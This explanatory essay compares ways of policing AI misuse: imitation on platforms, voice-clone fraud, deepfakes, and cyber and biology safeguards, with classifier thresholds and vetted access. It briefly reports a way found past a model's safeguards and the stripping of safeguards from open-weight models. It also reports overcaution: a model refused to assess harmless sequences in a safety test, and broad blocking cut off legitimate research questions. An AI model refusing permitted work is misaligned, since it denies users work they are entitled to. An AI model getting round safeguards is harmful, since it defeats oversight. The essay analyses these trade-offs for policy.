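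Fraudsters who advertise with a celebrity's face take their money from victims. Meta's documents give an average price of $1.28 per thousand showings for high-risk scam advertisements, so $10,000 taken from one victim pays for about 7.8 million showings. If Meta doubled the price, the same $10,000 would still pay for 3.9 million. Higher prices drive out less successful scammers, but the most successful can easily afford to pay more, so to stop them Meta would have to refuse to sell them advertising space.

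## What carries over to policing other misuse of AI?

Music services and video platforms have advantages in policing imitation that are absent for many other kinds of AI misuse. A few companies handle the content and can scan it. They usually also pay the uploader, so they can withhold payment. The person imitated is identifiable and can complain, which settles whether they gave permission, something a detector can't determine. Most mistakes are reversible, since a platform can restore a song and pay the royalties it withheld.

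These conditions hold only partly even for imitation. Scammers who use a celebrity's face collect payment outside the platform, and an unsigned singer may never find the imitation of her. Imitations are common enough for a platform to investigate a sample and estimate how often its software is wrong, which is much harder when the misuse is very rare.

| | Imitation on platforms | Voice-clone fraud by telephone | Intimate deepfakes | Use of AI models for cyberattacks or dangerous biology |
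|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the content? | The platform | Nobody but the victim; the bank sees the payment | The host, except in encrypted chats | The developer, unless the model runs on the user's own computer |
| Can anyone withhold money? | Usually | The bank, for a short time | Rarely | Rarely |
| Can the victim complain in time? | Often | Usually only after paying | Only after the harm has begun | No |
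| Can someone undo a wrong block? | Mostly | Yes, by releasing the payment | Yes | Yes |
| Can someone undo a miss? | Partly | Seldom | No | Sometimes not at all |

### Voice-clone fraud by telephone

A fraudster uses AI to imitate the voice of a grandson or a company director on the phone and urgently asks for money. The phone company carries the call but doesn't normally listen to it. There is no upload to scan, demote or remove, and the call ends before anyone could review it.

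Software on the recipient's phone could check calls for cloned voices instead, but cloned calls are too rare for this to work well. Suppose 1,000 people each answer ten calls a day and one of them gets a cloned call in a year. The best speech detector described earlier had a false positive rate of 0.1% on benchmark recordings. At that rate, it would raise about 3,650 false alarms a year to catch one fraud, and people would soon learn to ignore it.

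A bank has fewer events to check, and each gives it more information. Suppose its customers make a million payments a day, 100 of them to fraudsters. A check with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would stop about 10,000 legitimate payments to catch 90 fraudulent ones. If the bank checks only large payments to new recipients, it might examine 20,000 payments that include 80 of the frauds. The same check would then catch 72 frauds and stop about 200 legitimate payments, few enough for staff to phone every customer. The bank can do this without ever learning whether the voice was a clone, a human mimic or a stranger with a convincing story.

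Since October 2024, banks in the United Kingdom have had a strong reason to look for fraud, because they must generally refund customers who are tricked into sending money within the country, up to £85,000 a claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. The receiving bank is in a similar position to a music distributor, because it opened the fraudster's account and could have checked who he was. The rule doesn't cover payments made in cash, by gift card or by transfer abroad.

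When a fraudster clones someone's voice for a phone call, that person can do almost nothing, since nobody can search other people's calls for her voice. The person who answers can take the easiest precaution, which is to hang up and call back on a known number. The FBI has also advised families to agree on a secret word. Both methods work however good the clone is.

### Intimate deepfakes

Intimate deepfakes are closer to the platform cases because they have a host and a victim who can recognise herself and request removal under the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

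The main difficulty is removing images quickly enough. If views of a picture halved each day, as in the earlier example, a platform could comply with the Act by removing it after 48 hours, when three quarters of the audience would already have seen it. Labels don't help much either. A fan who hears a fake song loses little after learning that it is fake, but a sexual image can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows that AI made it.

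Hash matching only catches copies of images that have already been hashed. Someone who fears that a former partner will post a real photograph can submit its hash to StopNCII.org in advance. The target of a deepfake usually can't, because she doesn't see the picture until it is already circulating.

People who post nudified pictures often want to hurt someone rather than earn money, so they lose nothing from demonetisation. The companies that sell "nudify" tools do earn money, and they need advertising, app stores and card payments, which a small number of large companies supply. The FTC's 2026 warning letters to 12 nudify companies and Mantzarlis's audit of their advertisements on Meta both focus on the sellers.

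Changing the generator can also work quickly when one company owns both the generator and the host. In January 2026 the UK regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X, whose users had been using its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised pictures of real women and post them publicly. X then restricted what Grok would do with photographs of real people. The restriction applied to every Grok user but did not affect apps built with image models that anyone can download.

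### Cyberattacks and dangerous biology

When someone uses an AI model through its developer's website or service, the developer can see the request and refuse it before any harm has happened, a chance that platforms almost never get. But the developer has no payment to withhold from the user, and it can't rely on complaints because the eventual victim doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

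Developers' reports suggest that serious misuse is rare among their users, though the reports cover only the cases the developers caught. OpenAI said in October 2025, when ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including some that ran scams or covert propaganda. But even one case can matter a great deal. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it identified as Chinese state-sponsored had used its Claude models to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few.

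Anthropic looks for such requests with safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that read a conversation while the main model is answering. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version aimed mainly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous system. Almost all of these flags must be false alarms, because real attempts are so rare. On a service with 100 million exchanges a day, the new version would cut daily flags from about 380,000 to about 50,000.

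The previous system also added 23% to computing costs. The new one costs a fortieth as much as a single classifier that examines every exchange equally closely. It saves money partly by using a cheap first check that passes only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one, and partly by reusing calculations the main model has already made.

Safeguards against a broader range of requests interrupt people far more often. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, passes some cybersecurity and biology questions to a weaker Claude model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happens in under 5% of sessions. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05%, because a session can contain many exchanges and the figure includes correct interventions.

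#### When a miss costs thousands of times more

The removal threshold worked out earlier is very low when one miss could be a catastrophe. Suppose people ask a model a million biology questions, and 100 come from people who intend harm. A classifier sorts the questions into four groups. All the numbers are invented.

| Group | Questions | Harmful | Chance that a question is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
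| Everyday health and schoolwork | 900,000 | 0 | None |
| Clinical and general laboratory work | 90,000 | 1 | 0.001% |
| Professional research on dangerous organisms | 9,900 | 9 | 0.09% |
| Openly suspicious | 100 | 90 | 90% |

The developer then blocks every group whose chance of harm is above the threshold.

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Threshold | Legitimate questions blocked | Harmful questions missed |
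|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 5,000 times as much | 0.02% | 9,901 | 1 |
| 200,000 times as much | 0.0005% | 99,900 | 0 |

If one miss counts as much as 5,000 false alarms, blocking does less harm overall, even though 99% of the blocked questions are legitimate. Blocking the research group's questions as well prevents nine misses, which count as much as 45,000 false alarms, and causes 9,891 false alarms. Only about 1% of all legitimate questions are blocked, which looks tolerable on average, but the researchers lose every question they ask while people with everyday questions notice nothing.

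Such a low threshold is also hard to apply, because probabilities this small are hard to measure. By the rule of thumb used earlier, a developer who investigated 10,000 blocked questions and found no attacker could conclude only that the true share of attackers was below about 0.03%, so it could still exceed the 0.02% threshold. The cost of a catastrophe is also a guess, and the table shows how much the threshold depends on it.

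Anthropic made this trade when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but did so because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic" (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In August 2026 it retrained the classifier to recognise harmless questions in more detail, which reduced biology interventions by about 85% in its tests. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results benefited most. Fable still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5.

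Passing a question to a weaker model is like demoting a track on a music service, and for the same reason it is justified at an even lower probability of misuse.

Cybersecurity safeguards went through similar changes. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promised users of its coding tool about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that allowed people to search for software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. According to the model's technical documentation, Anthropic also widened its safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose, because the model had become better at cyber tasks. When a model is more capable, a missed case of misuse can do more harm, so the threshold for blocking falls even as the classifier becomes more accurate.

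The next version, Fable 5.2, blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Pogorelec (2026), *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. If Anthropic measured all these reductions the same way, Fable 5.2 would make about 16% as many cyber interventions as Fable 5 originally did, and about 9% as many in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Outsiders can see a fall in false alarms, but they could barely detect a rise in misses.

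Caution can get in the way of safety work. *BioFirewall* (2026), a proposal for screening genetic designs, includes a test in which AI models had to assess 200 sequences, 100 of them stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 94, including 37 of the harmless ones. Its refusals to assess the toxin stand-ins were also failures, because the task was to identify them. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none, and neither did a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 141 recorded calls.

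#### Fuller access for vetted users

A developer can reduce the harm to legitimate users by finding out who they are. In the example above, suppose that recognised institutions send 8,000 of the 9,900 research questions, and that checking who sent them lowers the chance of harm from each to one in 10,000. That is below the 0.02% threshold, so the developer can answer them. False alarms fall from 9,901 to about 1,900, while expected misses rise by 0.8. Since one miss counts as much as 5,000 false alarms, the extra misses are as bad as 4,000 false alarms, but the developer avoids about 8,000.

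Vetting can leave people without an institution behind them worse off. Once the vetted users are out of the general pool, the average chance of harm from each of the remaining 1,900 questions rises from 0.09% to about 0.4%, which gives the developer more reason to block those questions. Unsigned musicians have a similar problem when platforms reserve their best tools for labels and managers.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 share the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards, while organisations doing defensive security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Security teams apply through the Cyber Verification Program, which has three levels of access. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the program exists because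 the same skills help a defender fix a flaw and an attacker exploit it, so the public models "block most cyber work".

Anthropic's help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, explains how the company vets them. An organisation proves its identity, describes its security work and confirms that it has certain protections. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. Independent researchers can get only the Defense Access level. Anthropic and the US government together review every applicant for the top level. Anthropic may turn down organisations that it can't verify, whose main business isn't defence against attacks, or whose government might force them to hand over access. It is also more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

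After approval, Anthropic normally keeps data from the programme to watch for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access. A stolen vetted account would be valuable to an attacker, so members with Defense Access have until 15 December 2026 to adopt login methods that resist phishing. The help page lists reasons for refusal but doesn't describe an appeal like the one Content ID offers.

OpenAI also runs a trusted-access programme. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. A security firm that fails the vetting could lose customers to a rival that passes, however good its staff are. Someone other than the developer should hear appeals, for the same reason that Content ID claimants should not be the only judges of their own claims.

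### Where to intervene

People who want to limit the misuse of AI disagree about whether to focus mainly on controlling the models, controlling the places where people publish content or move money, or making society better able to withstand attacks.

#### Control at the model

Controls on a model can prevent harm, which matters most when the harm is irreversible. The writer Derek Thompson goes further than developers' voluntary safeguards and supports government limits on what companies may release because, he argues, AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee.

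In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reply to him that such limits restrict companies and ordinary users for harms that other people might cause. They also think the limits would have to become steadily stricter, because keeping a capability out of circulation means controlling every model that has it. Nuclear controls could rely on enriched uranium being hard to get, but the basic techniques for building AI are well known.

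The clearest limit on this approach is open-weight models, which anyone can download. Once someone has a copy on their own computer, the developer can't see requests, adjust a threshold or close an account, and the user can remove the model's safeguards. Kapoor and Narayanan say open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Anthropic says rivals can extract a closed model's abilities by collecting its answers through thousands of fake accounts, then release the result without adequate safeguards.

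A strict control can disrupt legitimate use while preventing little misuse, as happened in June 2026. Amazon researchers reported a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its launch, and the US government responded by barring foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company couldn't verify nationality quickly enough, so it suspended the model for everyone from 12 June until 1 July. Anthropic found in tests that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, including Kimi K2.7, which comes from a Chinese series of downloadable models. It then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but causes more false alarms in routine coding.

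Controls on the strongest models can still help. Anthropic says that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, not to the abilities that set Mythos apart. Keeping those abilities from attackers for even a few months gives defenders time to fix flaws, though it only postpones attacks if nobody uses that time. For example, if there are 1,000 serious flaws and defenders with early access can fix 100 a month, a four-month lead lets them fix 400 before attackers get an equally good model.

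#### Control where people publish or pay

Controls at the point of publication or payment work regardless of which model made the content, so they still work when people use open-weight models. A song played by bots earns nothing if the streaming service excludes those plays, and a bank can stop a fraudulent transfer without knowing how the caller imitated a voice. The platform or bank usually has evidence that the model's developer lacks, such as who uploaded the file or where the money went.

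This approach fails when someone can do damage without an audience or a payment. Someone who breaks into a hospital's network to destroy its records doesn't need to publish anything or collect any money. An attacker who demands a ransom has to collect it, which gives payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges a chance to intervene, but only after the attack. A company in a good position to act may also earn more by not acting, as Meta's scam advertisements showed.

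#### Investment in resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They favour many kinds of defence, including making AI systems themselves safe, and call resilience the most neglected kind. Resilience is the ability to withstand and recover from an attack, whoever launches it and whatever tool they use. In the Knight essay, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and payments to people who report software flaws. They point out that destructive worms spread in the internet's early years, and that better software and faster patching reduced the damage without any limit on access to computers.

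Brian Jackson of the research organisation RAND reaches a similar conclusion about competition between countries. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) warns that damaging AI incidents may become a lasting feature of economic life, so a country's gains from AI will depend on what remains after it has paid for those incidents. Developers have also put some money into resilience. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software.

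Resilience has to come from thousands of separate organisations, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has a poor record of coordinating them. They also accept that attackers may have the advantage for a time. Even if defences eventually catch up, small hospitals could be attacked before they fix their systems, and deaths from a new pathogen can't be reversed.

Their biological example relies on the kind of checkpoint that platforms use. They want companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders better. Such a company sees the order, knows the customer and can refuse to ship, and a mistaken refusal delays a scientist's work. Screening meets most of the conditions that make imitation easier to police, and it applies equally to someone who got instructions from an open-weight model or from a textbook.

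The positions differ mainly in how far each would restrict models for ordinary users, and less in the measures they list. The value of a restriction depends largely on what defenders can finish before an ability spreads. They can patch many software flaws within a few months, so restricting a model briefly can bring lasting protection if they use that time. Better DNA screening and faster vaccine production take longer to build, so a few months' delay achieves less against biological attacks, where missing a single one could do far more harm.
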